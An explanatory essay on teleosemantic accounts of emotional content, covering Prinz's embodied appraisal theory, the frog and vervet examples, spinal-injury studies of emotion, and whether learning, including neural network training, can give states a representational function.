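# Teleosemantic accounts of emotional content and whether learning can confer representational function

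## What does it mean for an emotion to represent something?

Teleosemantic theories in the philosophy of mind hold that what a mental state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published early versions in 1984, mainly to explain belief, desire and perception, and other philosophers later applied the idea to emotions. Jesse Prinz, the best known of them, argues that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body that also represents how one is faring. On such accounts, fear represents danger and sadness represents loss because evolution or learning set them up to respond to those things. It is unsettled how far learning can give states such functions. The question now also bears on artificial neural networks, which get their abilities from training, because researchers have found states that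 resemble emotions in some of these networks.

Suppose a woman walks past a gate in the dark, hears a dog bark behind it and becomes afraid of the dog. The dog is old, nearly blind and fond of strangers. Her fear is mistaken, even though she is right that there is a dog.

When a woman hears a bark and fears a harmless dog, the dog is the particular object of her fear, the thing she is afraid of. Danger is its formal object, the property she implicitly ascribes to the dog by being afraid of it. Anthony Kenny drew this distinction in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses it to define a fitting emotion as one whose particular object has the property that the emotion ascribes to it. The woman's fear is not fitting because the dog is not dangerous. The bark is the trigger, the event that set off her fear, and she need not be afraid of it. A recorded bark from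 a burglar alarm could have frightened her just as much with no dog there.

An emotion's particular objects vary widely (people fear dogs, exams and bankruptcy), but its formal object stays the same. Some emotions are hard to fit into this scheme. A person can be angry about how life has turned out without being angry at anyone in particular, and a depressed or elated person may not be able to name anything the feeling is about. Peter Goldie answers that moods take the whole world as their object. Shargel doubts that emotions have particular objects at all. People in some psychology experiments seem confused about what their emotion is about, but Shargel argues that it has no particular object for them to be confused about. On this view, fear makes anything that looks dangerous look more dangerous, whatever caused the fear. If Shargel is right, the woman's fear was never directed at the dog,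 but a theory of emotional content must still explain its special connection with danger.

### Core relational themes

The same dog may threaten a toddler and be no threat to a vet, so danger is a relation between the dog and the person who meets it. The psychologist Richard Lazarus built his theory of emotion around such relations, and called the one that belongs to each type of emotion its core relational theme. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (Lazarus 1993) lists fifteen of these themes. Anger goes with "a demeaning offense against me and mine", fright with an immediate and overwhelming physical danger, guilt with having broken a moral rule, sadness with an irrevocable loss, and happiness with reasonable progress towards a goal. If one spouse feels slighted by a quarrel and the other sees it as a threat to the marriage, then on Lazarus's list the first should be angry and the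 second anxious.

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from experiments in the 1960s in which Lazarus and his colleagues showed people distressing films, including a safety film about bloody woodworking accidents, and played a recorded passage beforehand. Some viewers heard that the accidents were staged, some heard an invitation to watch with detachment, and others heard a passage that dwelt on the suffering. Compared with viewers who heard no passage, the first two groups reported less distress and had weaker heart rate and skin conductance reactions, while the last group had stronger reactions. Everyone saw the same film, so the trigger alone cannot have determined the reaction. These experiments support the idea that evaluation matters, but they measured how much stress people felt, not which emotion they had, so the particular entries on the list remain proposals.

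Lazarus offered the themes as an account of the evaluations that cause emotions. Philosophers who hold that fear represents danger also use them as a list of formal objects. That step needs an argument, because effects don't always represent their causes. Sunburn, for example, does not represent the sun. Not everyone agrees that danger is part of what fear represents. Milona (2021) discusses a rival view on which the evaluation lies in the attitude: the woman's fear is about the dog, and "dangerous" describes how she regards it, much as believing and doubting are two ways of regarding the same claim. Milona defends the more common view that types of emotion differ in their content. Teleosemantic accounts of emotion share this assumption, so they must explain where the content comes from.

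### Why carrying information is not enough

If fear represents danger, it must also be able to misrepresent it, so representing danger takes more than carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke cannot be mistaken. If a stage machine fills a theatre with smoke and nothing is burning, a person who runs for the exit has made an error, but the smoke was simply not a sign of fire in that building.

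In Fred Dretske's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C given R is one, so long as certain background conditions hold. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain. The woman's fear represented the dog as dangerous when it was not, so representing danger must be different from indicating it.

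Loosening the requirement does not help much. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. Dangerous dogs cause fear, and so do harmless dogs that bark in the dark. If every cause is part of the content, then the woman's fear meant something like "danger, or a harmless dog barking in the dark", and it was accurate. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Anything that might have counted as an error becomes part of the content, so the state can never be wrong. The theory needs a way to distinguish the right causes from the wrong ones, but it cannot rely on a mind to distinguish them, because it is meant to explain minds and what they represent.

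### Functions, and how they let a state be wrong

Biologists distinguish what a trait is for from what it happens to do. Hearts pump blood and, as a side effect, make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because it helped earlier animals survive and so led natural selection to favour hearts. A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why selection favoured the trait or kept it. Karen Neander carefully defined this idea for physiology in 1991. On her definition, a trait's function is to do whatever earlier traits of its type did that contributed to the fitness of an organism's ancestors and thereby caused selection of the genes behind the trait.

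A trait can have a function that it is failing to perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on the history of such glands and not on what this one can do today. Saying that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin describes that history without prescribing anything.

On a teleosemantic account, fear can be wrong. Suppose animals have fear because their ancestors that became afraid in the presence of danger froze or fled, and so left more offspring. Then fear has the function of occurring when there is danger. If an animal becomes afraid of a harmless dog, its fear occurs without the danger that explains why animals have fear, and teleosemantic theorists call this misrepresentation.

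Most frights are false alarms, but on a teleosemantic account, how often fear coincides with danger does not settle what it represents. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of the eagle calls, though Papineau does not claim this of real vervets. A needless glance upward does a monkey very little harm, but missing an eagle may kill it. If the second harm is a thousand times the first, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is better than about one in a thousand, so nearly every call may be false. The call still means "eagle", because the false alarms did the monkeys no good, and only the calls that coincided with eagles help to explain why monkeys call. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though almost all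 of them die without doing so.

### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are mostly insects, but in a laboratory they may be pellets. Has a frog that snaps at a pellet made a mistake?

The history of selection does not by itself settle what a frog's perceptual state represents, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. The heart's function is to pump rather than to thump because only the pumping helped ancestral animals. In the frog's case, both candidates for what is represented, small dark moving things and food, played a causal role, since ancestral frogs got fed by detecting the former. Selection favoured the whole chain, from the dark speck to the full stomach, so a theory of content has to specify which link the state represents.

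Millikan and Papineau explain what a signal represents by looking at the system that uses it. For Papineau, if a system responds to a state with some behaviour, and the system's biological purpose is to achieve some end, the state represents the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves that end. The frog snaps to get food, and snapping succeeds only when food is in front of its tongue. The signal therefore means something like "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Millikan treats a beaver's tail-splash the same way. Other beavers dive for cover when they hear it, and diving helps them only if danger is nearby, so the splash means danger at that place and time.

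Neander bases a signal's content on the system that produces it. Martinez, in a review of her *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), quotes the book's central rule that a sensory state has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that makes it has the function of producing such states in response to Cs, in virtue of their being C. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the signal means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly even though the pellet isn't food. The theory still allows for misrepresentation, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

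Each reading faces an objection. Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's with a thought experiment. His imaginary creatures, the kimu, acquire by mutation a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, and so happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Only this escape explains why the mutation spread. If the use of a state fixes its content, the state means "no snorf here", even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and would approach one that carried a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and answers that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise can represent something as food, although nobody can see nutritional value. The objection to Neander's reading concerns the words "in virtue of". Martinez points out that Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, whose 1959 study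 of frogs loosely inspired the philosophers' example, wrote of a system for detecting "an accessible bug". In some contexts it is fair to say that the frog responds to bugs by responding to how they look, and then the producer rule seems to allow "bug" as well.

Whether the using systems or the producing system fixes content makes a large difference to fear. Danger is more like nutrition than like darkness or movement, because the senses pick up only signs of it. If the using systems fix the content, it is fairly easy to show that fear represents danger, since freezing and fleeing help when there is danger and waste effort otherwise. The woman at the gate then misrepresented her situation, as the frog did with the pellet. If the producing system fixes the content, someone has to show that whatever produces fear responds to danger as such, and not just to loud sudden noises. If it responds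 only to the noises, her fear was an accurate response to a bark. Neander limited her theory to sensory and perceptual states, so it applies directly to emotions only if they are perceptions, as Prinz holds.

### Learning and training

The functions discussed so far come from natural selection. But a fear of barking dogs often comes from an experience with one particular dog. Several teleosemantic theorists, including Dretske and Papineau, allow that an individual's learning can also give a state a function, though they disagree about how.

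Psychologists distinguish two basic kinds of conditioning. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a neutral stimulus because that stimulus has accompanied another that already provoked a response. If a dog barks just before biting a child, the child may later fear the bark alone. In operant conditioning, an animal does something more or less often because of the consequences of doing it before. A child who gets past the dog unharmed by crossing the road will cross sooner the next day.

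Artificial neural networks learn differently. A network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Gradient training adjusts these weights in small steps to lower a measured error. At each step, the program calculates how steeply the error would rise as each weight increased, then subtracts a small multiple of that slope from the weight. Nothing reproduces or dies, and usually a single network changes rather than a population of competitors. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning then shapes its answers using examples, people's ratings or automatic rewards.

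Gradient training shares something with the history that gave hearts their function, because a network's weights have their current values partly due to the effects of earlier values. If learning can confer a function, for example on a bitten child's fear of barking, does training a network count as the right kind of learning?

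## How does the embodied appraisal theory give emotions their content?

In the 1880s William James and Carl Lange independently argued that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's body. On their view, a frightened woman's heart races first, and her fear is the feeling of this and other bodily changes. Most people suppose instead that her heart races because she is afraid. James and Lange's view makes it hard to see how fear could be about danger, because a feeling of one's heart, lungs and stomach seems to be about those organs.

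In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz (2004) keeps the bodily part of this view but argues that the feelings represent core relational themes. He calls emotions embodied appraisals because they represent, through the body, how a situation bears on one's well-being.

### The argument

The argument in the book's third chapter goes roughly like this:

1. A mental state represents something if that thing reliably causes the state, and if evolution or learning put the state in place to detect that thing. In Prinz's phrase, a representation is "set up to be set off by" what it represents.
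2. Bodily changes reliably cause emotions.
3. Core relational themes also reliably cause emotions, by causing the bodily changes.
4. If emotions had the function of detecting bodily changes, it would be hard to explain why we have them and why we act on them as we do. If they have the function of detecting core relational themes, both are easy to explain.
5. So emotions have the function of detecting the themes, not the bodily changes.
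6. So emotions represent the themes.

Prinz takes the first premise from Dretske. One of his illustrations is a type of cell in the visual system that responds to edges. A thin crack can also make such a cell fire. But our ancestors passed these cells on because the cells responded to edges, so a cell that fires at a crack misrepresents it as an edge.

Premises 2 and 3 are about what Prinz calls registering. A state registers whatever reliably causes it, whether or not it has the function of detecting that thing. Fear registers both a racing heart and danger, so premise 4 is needed to determine which of them fear represents.

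Prinz argues that emotions do not represent bodily changes such as a racing heart, because an animal gains very little from knowing that its blood vessels have narrowed. Running away also makes sense as a response to danger, but not as a response to a fast pulse. He also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's studies of people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their memory and intelligence are intact, but they go into business with untrustworthy partners and lose their friends. Damasio thinks they cannot anticipate how the results of their choices will make them feel. If feelings represented only bodily changes, it would be puzzling that losing the ability to foresee them does so much harm. Damasio's solution was to add a mental evaluation to the bodily perception, but Prinz thinks this is unnecessary because the perception already represents something that matters.

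### How a racing heart can represent danger

An animal is a dog because of its genome or ancestry, but we recognise dogs by their fur, barking and wagging tails. Prinz calls the underlying property the real content of our concept of a dog, and the features we use to detect it the nominal content. The concept represents dogs because dogs reliably have those features.

Fear's real content, in the same sense, is danger, and its nominal content is a set of bodily changes such as a racing heart and tense muscles. These changes accompany danger because they prepare an animal to run or fight. When the woman at the gate hears the bark, the sound sets off changes in her body, and her fear is her brain's perception of those changes. She does not have to think "I am in danger", although such a thought can also start the process, as when a student opens an exam paper.

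According to Prinz, Lazarus wrongly assumed that because his themes are complex, the mind must make a complex judgement to represent them. A toddler can be sad, for instance, without having a concept of the irrevocable. Prinz uses another of Dretske's examples, a gadget that warns drivers of police radar. Its beep has no part that means "police" and no part that means "radar", but it represents police radar because police radar sets it off and its makers built it for that purpose. Sadness can represent an irrevocable loss in the same way, without one part for the loss and another for its being irrevocable.

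Fear has parts, unlike the beep, since it registers the heart, the muscles and the skin. But these parts do not correspond to parts of danger, because a racing heart is not part of danger. Prinz contrasts fear with a device that recognises the letter A by detecting the two sloping lines and the crossbar that make it up.

The radar detector example shows that a simple state can represent a complex property, but not that fear does so. Engineers gave the detector's beep its function, but fear had no designer, so any function it has must come from its history.

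### Losses that nobody has noticed

If all that frightening things have in common is that they frighten us, then fear represents whatever causes it and can never be mistaken. Prinz considers a solution based on John Locke's account of colour, but doubts that it works for emotions. On this account, to be red is to have the power to produce a certain experience in normal people under normal conditions, so a person who sees red after pressing on an eyeball is mistaken because the conditions were not normal. Applied to emotions, the account would not explain why some things frighten us and others don't, and normal conditions are hard to specify. We also experience redness as being on the surface of a tomato, but rage as a state of ourselves.

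Prinz prefers to look for something that the causes of an emotion share apart from their effect on us. A child's death, a divorce, a low grade and a mislaid pair of sunglasses can all make someone sad, and each is the loss of something the person valued. Loss, like danger, is relative to the person. A sadist who smiles at a child's death has lost nothing he values, but he would lose something he values if the police took away his freedom to find victims.

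Loss depends on what someone values, but not on anyone representing it as a loss. A man whose pet turtle has died has already lost it, even if he has not yet looked in the tank. Danger is similar, since radiation harmed people before anyone knew it existed. Emotions can therefore be wrong, as when sadness represents a loss that has not happened. Prinz's examples include sadness caused by alcohol, by music or merely by making a sad face, and perhaps some clinical depression.

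It may seem harsh to say that someone saddened by a slow piece of music is making a mistake. Prinz could reply that her sadness can misrepresent her situation even if she believes nothing false, just as a stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. But if music reliably caused sadness, it would be one of the things that sadness registers. To call her sadness an error, Prinz has to show that sadness has the function of detecting losses and not songs, so this verdict also depends on premise 4.

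### Does emotion really follow the body?

James supported his view with a thought experiment. He thought that if we imagined terror without the feelings of a pounding heart, trembling and shallow breath, only a cold judgement would be left. Lange pointed out that alcohol can relieve grief and fear (though alcohol also acts directly on the brain). Prinz adds brain scans by Damasio and colleagues, in which areas that monitor the body became active while people felt emotions. This evidence fits James's view, but most of it also fits the commonsense view that the emotion comes first and the brain then monitors its bodily effects.

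James thought the crucial test of his theory would be someone who had lost all bodily feeling. Spinal injuries come fairly close, because they interrupt signals between the brain and the body below the injury, and a higher injury interrupts more of them. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men with such injuries, five at each of five levels of the spine. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after. The men reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement, and those with higher injuries tended to report larger drops. All five men with injuries in the neck said they felt less fear. One had dropped a cigarette in bed where he could not reach it, and was surprised that he did not feel afraid. Another said he called himself afraid before exams but was "not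 all tense and shaky, with that hollow feeling in my stomach". But 23 of the 25 men said they wept or choked up more easily than before. That increase need not count against James's theory, since tears and a lump in the throat come from parts of the body that most of these injuries leave connected.

Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher got a very different result in 1988. As Prinz reports it, their patients described intense emotions and rated their fear higher than the comparison groups did. The researchers suggested several reasons why Hohmann's patients might have reported less emotion. Therapists in the 1960s encouraged patients to be stoical, later emotions may have seemed dull compared with the injury, and the men had grown older and led less active lives. Prinz replies that the patients in the 1988 study may have exaggerated their emotions to avoid stigma, or forgotten what their emotions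 were like before. All of these explanations are possible, and neither side had a good way to check them.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, used a more careful design and also failed to find Hohmann's effect. They visited 37 patients at home and asked them to recall fear and anger from before and after the injury, matched for situation and stakes. They scored bodily sensations ("My hands were shaky") separately from wishes and judgements, which they called mental responses. Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for mental responses rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the average bodily score stayed at 7.6. The patients also rated changes in five emotions on twenty scales, and the average indicated more emotion since the injury on eighteen of them.

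Bermond and colleagues suspect that Hohmann got his result partly because he asked for a notable experience before the injury but only a comparable one after it. He also ran the interviews himself, and he expected a decline. When Bermond and colleagues told their own patients at the end that most theories of emotion give bodily feedback an important role, about a fifth changed their minds about how emotional they were. Hohmann worried instead about interviews run by outsiders. Some of his patients admitted giving false answers to an earlier, able-bodied interviewer because they did not want to seem odd.

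Bermond and colleagues conclude that emotion does not need feedback from the body. Their averages don't establish this, because the patients' bodily feelings had not declined on average either. Some patients described feelings in parts of the body that should have had no sensation. The stronger evidence is that patients with higher injuries tended to report a greater loss of bodily fear, but no matching loss on the mental side. But the mental items were statements such as "I wanted to be comforted and helped by someone", and James expected wishes and judgements to survive without the bodily feeling. One of Hohmann's patients said that he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Bermond's team and Hohmann may disagree less about what these people experience than about whether to call it an emotion.

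Later work has not settled the matter. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss two studies that found some reduction in emotion after spinal injury. In 1994 Montoya and Schandry found that people with spinal injuries were worse than others at sensing their own heartbeat and had less intense emotions, and that the two measures were correlated. In 2015 Pistoia and colleagues found that people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and anger-provoking scenes. Lucci and colleagues point out that emotions can also change because of depression, anxiety and chronic pain, which are common after spinal injury, or because of the upheaval in a person's life. They suggest comparing these patients with people who have had a breast or the prostate removed.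 Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, still read the evidence as showing that emotional experience is "markedly reduced".

A high spinal injury probably dulls the bodily side of fear and anger in some people without abolishing the emotions. Prinz can accept this for two reasons. The face and the chemistry of the blood still affect the brain after such an injury, and Damasio holds that the brain can also imitate a bodily change without the body taking part. The first reason is weakened somewhat by people with facial paralysis, whose emotions seem normal according to the review *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, though they still have feedback from the rest of the body. The problem with the second is that if the brain can produce the whole feeling by itself, no spinal injury could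 ever count against the claim that emotions are perceptions of the body.

Prinz's account of content also requires that different emotions involve different bodily changes. If fear and anger felt the same in the body, those feelings could not distinguish danger from insult. In 1924 Gregorio Marañón injected people with adrenaline and found that the feelings they reported depended on what they had been thinking about. Critics concluded that one bodily state can accompany many emotions. Prinz replies that people given the same injection may not be in the same bodily state a few minutes later. He cites a 1990 experiment in which Levenson, Ekman and Friesen took several bodily measurements while people posed emotional facial expressions. Heart rate rose more with anger and fear than with happiness, and the fingers warmed more with anger than with fear. Each emotion had its own pattern of changes,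 though no single measurement was unique to one emotion. The experiment covered only six emotions, however, and Prinz concedes that shame, jealousy and embarrassment may have no distinctive pattern. If so, the simple version of his theory can't explain how they come to represent different things.

### Is usefulness enough?

Prinz defends premise 4, the claim about what emotions are for, in about two pages. He asks what would make emotions worth having. If they tracked bodily changes that had no bearing on well-being, it would be a mystery why anyone acquired them. States that tracked danger and loss would help us survive even if they didn't track the body. He does not infer that emotions have the function of tracking the themes from the claim that the same themes cause them in every culture. He doubts that this is true of many emotions, and it would not be enough anyway, since bodily changes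 cause emotions everywhere too.

This shows that it is useful to have states that track the themes. Premise 5 is a stronger claim, because something can be useful without its usefulness explaining why it exists. The redness of blood helps us notice that we are bleeding, but that is probably not why blood is red. Prinz calls his suggestions about why we acquired each emotion "just first approximations", and in his next chapter he praises Paul Griffiths's warning that evolutionary stories are easy to make up.

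The gap matters more for some emotions than for others. Natural selection very likely played some part in linking fear to danger, because other animals also freeze or flee from threats, and those that don't may die. It's much less clear what past benefit would explain jealousy or embarrassment, or whether selection produced them at all.

Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, raises a different problem. Natural selection favours traits for their effects, not their causes, and the useful effect of fear is behaviour that suits a dangerous situation. But on James's ordering, the heart is already pumping and the muscles are tense, preparing the animal to escape, before fear occurs. Pineda finds it odd that an animal would prepare for a danger before it has any state that represents the danger.

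Part of this objection can be answered. A state's effect can explain why it has a particular cause, as with the vervets' eagle call, which helps only when there is an eagle. It is also not so odd for the body to react first, since on Prinz's account the animal has already seen or heard something before its heart speeds up. It is harder to say what an animal gains by perceiving its bodily changes, beyond what it gains by having them. Damasio's patients suggest that the perception may guide later choices. Experiments on conditioned fear suggest that it may also help to sustain a reaction. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* reports that brain rhythms that follow the breath helped to keep frightened animals frozen, but did not start the freezing. If such benefits explain why animals perceive these changes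 at all, Prinz has a reply to Pineda, but he would still need evidence that the perception brought these benefits in the past.

Another question is where an emotion's function comes from. Prinz writes that fear may arise "through genes or learning", and a little later he mentions culture as well, but he uses different standards for these histories. When he explains how learning gives the concept of a dog its content, he says that in simple cases the concept represents dogs because encounters with dogs first produced it, and he mentions no benefit. When he explains why fear represents danger, he appeals to the benefit. Suppose that a barking dog bites a child, and that learning gives her a new state, not just a new trigger for a fear she already had. The state might represent barking dogs if its content depends on what first produced it, or danger if its content depends on what makes it worth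 keeping, which is that it helps her avoid bites. Prinz's argument from survival does not settle which standard applies to learned emotions.

### Can a feeling represent a relation by itself?

Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, grants that emotional feelings might reliably accompany dangers and losses and be useful for that reason, but he denies that this shows they represent anything. He relies on Tyler Burge's distinction between perceiving something and merely being sensitive to it. Some bacteria swim away from light, which takes them to water with less oxygen, where they thrive. Burge thinks we can explain this fully by saying that the cells react to light and benefit from doing so, and that saying they represent the water accurately or inaccurately adds nothing.

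Burge holds that perception requires a system that picks out stable things from changing stimulation. For example, a plate seen from the side casts an oval image on the eye, but it still looks round. Herzberg argues that Prinz has not shown that emotional feelings do anything like this for danger or loss. They might just be useful reactions, like those of the bacteria.

Teleosemantic theorists can reply that Burge asks for too much. They already distinguish accuracy from usefulness, as with the vervets' false alarms. But if having the function of responding to something is enough to represent it, they will probably have to say that the bacteria represent things too. Whether that is acceptable depends on what we want the notion of representation to explain. This part of the dispute is not specific to emotions.

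Herzberg's other main objection relies on the fact that danger is a relation. To see that one box is behind another, a person normally has to see both boxes, and at the very least one of them. But the woman's feeling is a perception of her heart and muscles, and it does not present the dog to her. Herzberg thinks it does not present the woman either, since sensing a racing heart is not yet perceiving oneself as the one in danger. Prinz himself says that when someone grieves for a child, a separate mental state, not the sadness, represents the child's death. So the feeling would have to represent danger without representing anything dangerous or anyone in danger, and Herzberg does not see how a perception could do this.

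The best reply uses two ideas from Prinz's own chapter. The first comes from his example of a radar detector, whose beep has no part that stands for the driver but represents that there is police radar near her because it sounds in her car. In the same way, fear that occurs in the woman at the gate could represent that she is in danger, without any part that stands for her. The second idea is that emotions combine with other mental states, so sadness can represent a loss while an accompanying thought specifies what was lost. Prinz suggests that sadness together with the thought of a child's death means something like "a child has died, and what a loss!"

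This is a good answer to the claim that a feeling cannot represent a relation, but it does not show that anyone perceives danger by feeling afraid. Herzberg points out that Prinz's comparison with dogs suggests the opposite. We see a dog's fur and not its genome, so by analogy the woman feels her heart and not the danger. Slaby (2007), in *Affective intentionality and the feeling body*, thinks this misdescribes the experience. Frightened people mostly attend to what frightens them, not to their own chests, and he holds that the bodily feeling is part of how they experience it as a threat. Prinz can leave this question open because none of his six steps requires perception, and he says in a footnote that emotions might represent the themes without perceiving them. Applying Neander's theory to emotions, however, would require perception.

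Herzberg has a harder case. A parent hears on the phone that her child is in danger and becomes afraid. If fear represents danger to whoever has it, the parent's fear is about herself rather than her child. Prinz could say that she is indeed under threat, because she may lose someone she loves, but that makes her fear sound more self-centred than it is. Or he could say that her thought about the child determines who is in danger as well as what the threat is. The feeling would then contribute less to the emotion's content, and his view would move closer to Herzberg's.

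On Herzberg's view, people represent danger when they recognise a feeling as fear. The concept of fear links the feeling to a threat and to whoever is under threat, both of which people can identify through sight, memory or hearsay. This easily explains the parent's case. But it also implies that a baby or a rat that lacks the concept could be afraid without representing danger, which Herzberg accepts. A teleosemantic theorist would find this much harder to accept, because animals that flee without any concept of fear provide some of the best evidence that fear has the function of detecting danger.

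## Why danger, and not a snake, a racing heart or a call to flee?

One of our distant monkey ancestors sees a snake in the grass, its heart speeds up, it becomes afraid and it leaps away. Suppose monkeys that reacted this way tended to live longer than those that did not, and that this is why their descendants feel fear. Each time fear helped, there was a long, thin shape, a snake, a racing heart and a danger. Fear also led to flight, so its content might be closer to a command to flee than to a description. Natural selection favoured the whole sequence, so a teleosemantic theory has to explain why fear represents the danger and not another part of that sequence.

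The same problem arises for the frog, but it is harder for fear, because snakes, cliff edges and looming shadows don't look alike in the way that the things a frog snaps at do. And if Prinz is right that fear is a perception of the body, the monkey's fear responds to the snake only through its racing heart, which is then another candidate for what fear represents.

### What each rule implies

Prinz takes from Dretske the rule that a state represents what evolution or learning set it up to detect. This rule alone does not decide between the candidates, because ancestral fear detected danger by detecting snakes and heights, detected those through a racing heart, and every step contributed to fear's usefulness. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones point out in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that Prinz arrives at danger by also considering what the emotion is useful for, as theories like Millikan's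 do.

On Neander's rule, content depends on which property the producing system responds to, so it matters what that system includes. If it includes only the part of the brain that monitors the body, it responds to heart rate and muscle tension, and fear represents a racing heart, which is the result Prinz wanted to avoid. If it also includes the eyes and whatever speeds up the heart, it responds to snakes by their shape and movement and to heights by the look of a sudden drop, and fear represents a list of such appearances. A defender of the rule could exclude the racing heart by arguing that the brain monitors the heart only as a means of responding to whatever made it race. But fear would then represent the appearances, unless something in the monkey responds to danger itself and not only to its usual signs.

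Millikan's and Papineau's rule implies that fear represents danger, because fleeing helped ancestral monkeys only when something was about to harm them. Neither the mere presence of a snake nor a racing heart explains why fleeing was worthwhile. Carolyn Price applied Millikan's rule to emotions and concluded that fear represents an imminent threat to survival. Hufendiek (2016), in *Affordances and the normativity of emotions*, adds that a chemical description could not replace the word "danger" here, because venom makes a snake dangerous only in relation to a creature whose survival it threatens.

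This rule also leaves the content somewhat indeterminate. Poisonous fruit is dangerous, but a monkey that has eaten some gains nothing by running. Strictly, then, the rule gives the content "a danger that I can escape by fleeing or freezing", which is narrower than danger. And if snakes made monkeys leap while heights made them creep backwards, the rule might assign two contents. It gives a single content only if one state controls all these responses and they serve a common purpose. The narrower content is a minor problem, since Lazarus's own theme for fright was an immediate physical danger. The possibility that fear is several states is more serious, and only evidence about how animals' brains control these responses could rule it out.

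The rule also gives different results for states with different uses. *Affect Without Object* (Price, 2006) treats moods as states of vigilance. On this view, a person in an apprehensive mood is on the lookout for threats, which is different from feeling fear with no particular object.

If a state's content depends on what it has the function of bringing about, fear means something like "get away". But fear can also represent danger, just as a beaver's tail-splash both indicates danger and sends other beavers diving. Millikan thinks that many simple signals describe and command at the same time. In *Motivating Emotional Content*, Sheredos argues that emotions do too, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat their content as purely descriptive.

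### Does an explanation of fear need to mention danger?

Schroeter and colleagues accept that emotions reliably accompany the things we value or want to avoid, but they doubt that this is enough for representation. Many philosophers hope that emotions could help give words like "dangerous" and "unjust" their meaning and justify the beliefs we express with them, as sight does for "red" and "oval". Emotions could do this only if they represented values in a fairly demanding sense.

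Schroeter and colleagues propose testing whether the best explanation of a creature's behaviour has to mention what its states represent. Bacteria that steer by the earth's magnetic field fail this test, as do the bacteria in Burge's example. Saying that their internal magnetic structures represent the direction of safety, of oxygen-poor water or of magnetic north would not improve the explanation of why they swim down, and biologists have no serious dispute about which of these descriptions is right.

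To represent a snake as dangerous, a monkey's fear would have to contain something that stands for danger and combines with the monkey's representation of the snake. Otherwise the fear might be just a way of reacting to the snake. The fear would also have to be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how anyone interprets it, unlike a red flag, which means danger only because people take it to. Finally, it would have to attribute danger to the snake, not some simpler property.

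Schroeter and colleagues think there is a good case that vision meets all these requirements. The brain arguably has to match a visual representation with an auditory one to perceive a fire engine as one thing that is both red and loud. Vision also meets Burge's requirement of picking out stable things from changing stimulation, and it can misrepresent those things. They favour the view that a frog's vision attributes only the property of being small, dark and moving, because the frog will go on snapping at indigestible pellets indefinitely.

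They find no comparable case for emotions. Psychologists often call appraisals representations, but some mean only that an internal state helps to organise flexible behaviour. The monkey's fear might simply help it deal with the snake it sees, by holding its attention and readying its muscles. A startle also turns attention outwards, but we needn't suppose that it represents a property of being startling.

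Their objection to Millikan's rule uses the example of a five-year-old who chooses ice cream over broccoli because she likes sweet things. Natural selection probably gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were often nutritious, but it would be odd to say that she perceives the ice cream as rich in nutrients. If she did, and wanted nutrients, we would expect her to turn down artificially sweetened food. Similarly, danger may explain why fear evolved without being what any particular monkey's fear represents.

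Schroeter and colleagues also reject the popular argument that fear must be accurate or inaccurate because it can be fitting or unfitting. Salivation evolved to help animals digest food, so it is fitting when there is food, but nobody thinks that saliva represents food. Schroeter and colleagues claim only that nobody has yet made the case that emotions represent values, not that emotions don't represent them.

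Followers of Millikan can answer the point about saliva. As Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, her theory does not give content to everything that has a function, such as the heart. Content requires a signal that passes between a sender and a receiver that evolved to work together. A honeybee's dance is such a signal, because it guides other bees to food by corresponding to where the food is. Saliva acts on the food itself, whereas fear affects what an animal does through the systems that control its movements. Prinz would have to add to his rule to give this answer, because the rule does not require anything to use the state.

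The ice cream example is harder to answer. One answer is that content explains why behaviour succeeds, not just why it happens. Although the snake's shape explains why the monkey leapt, only the danger explains why leaping helped it. Mann and Pain make a similar claim about signals in general, that a signal's correspondence with the world explains the success of the behaviour it guides. Schroeter and colleagues could reply that this still explains why fear evolved and leaves open what is going on in the monkey.

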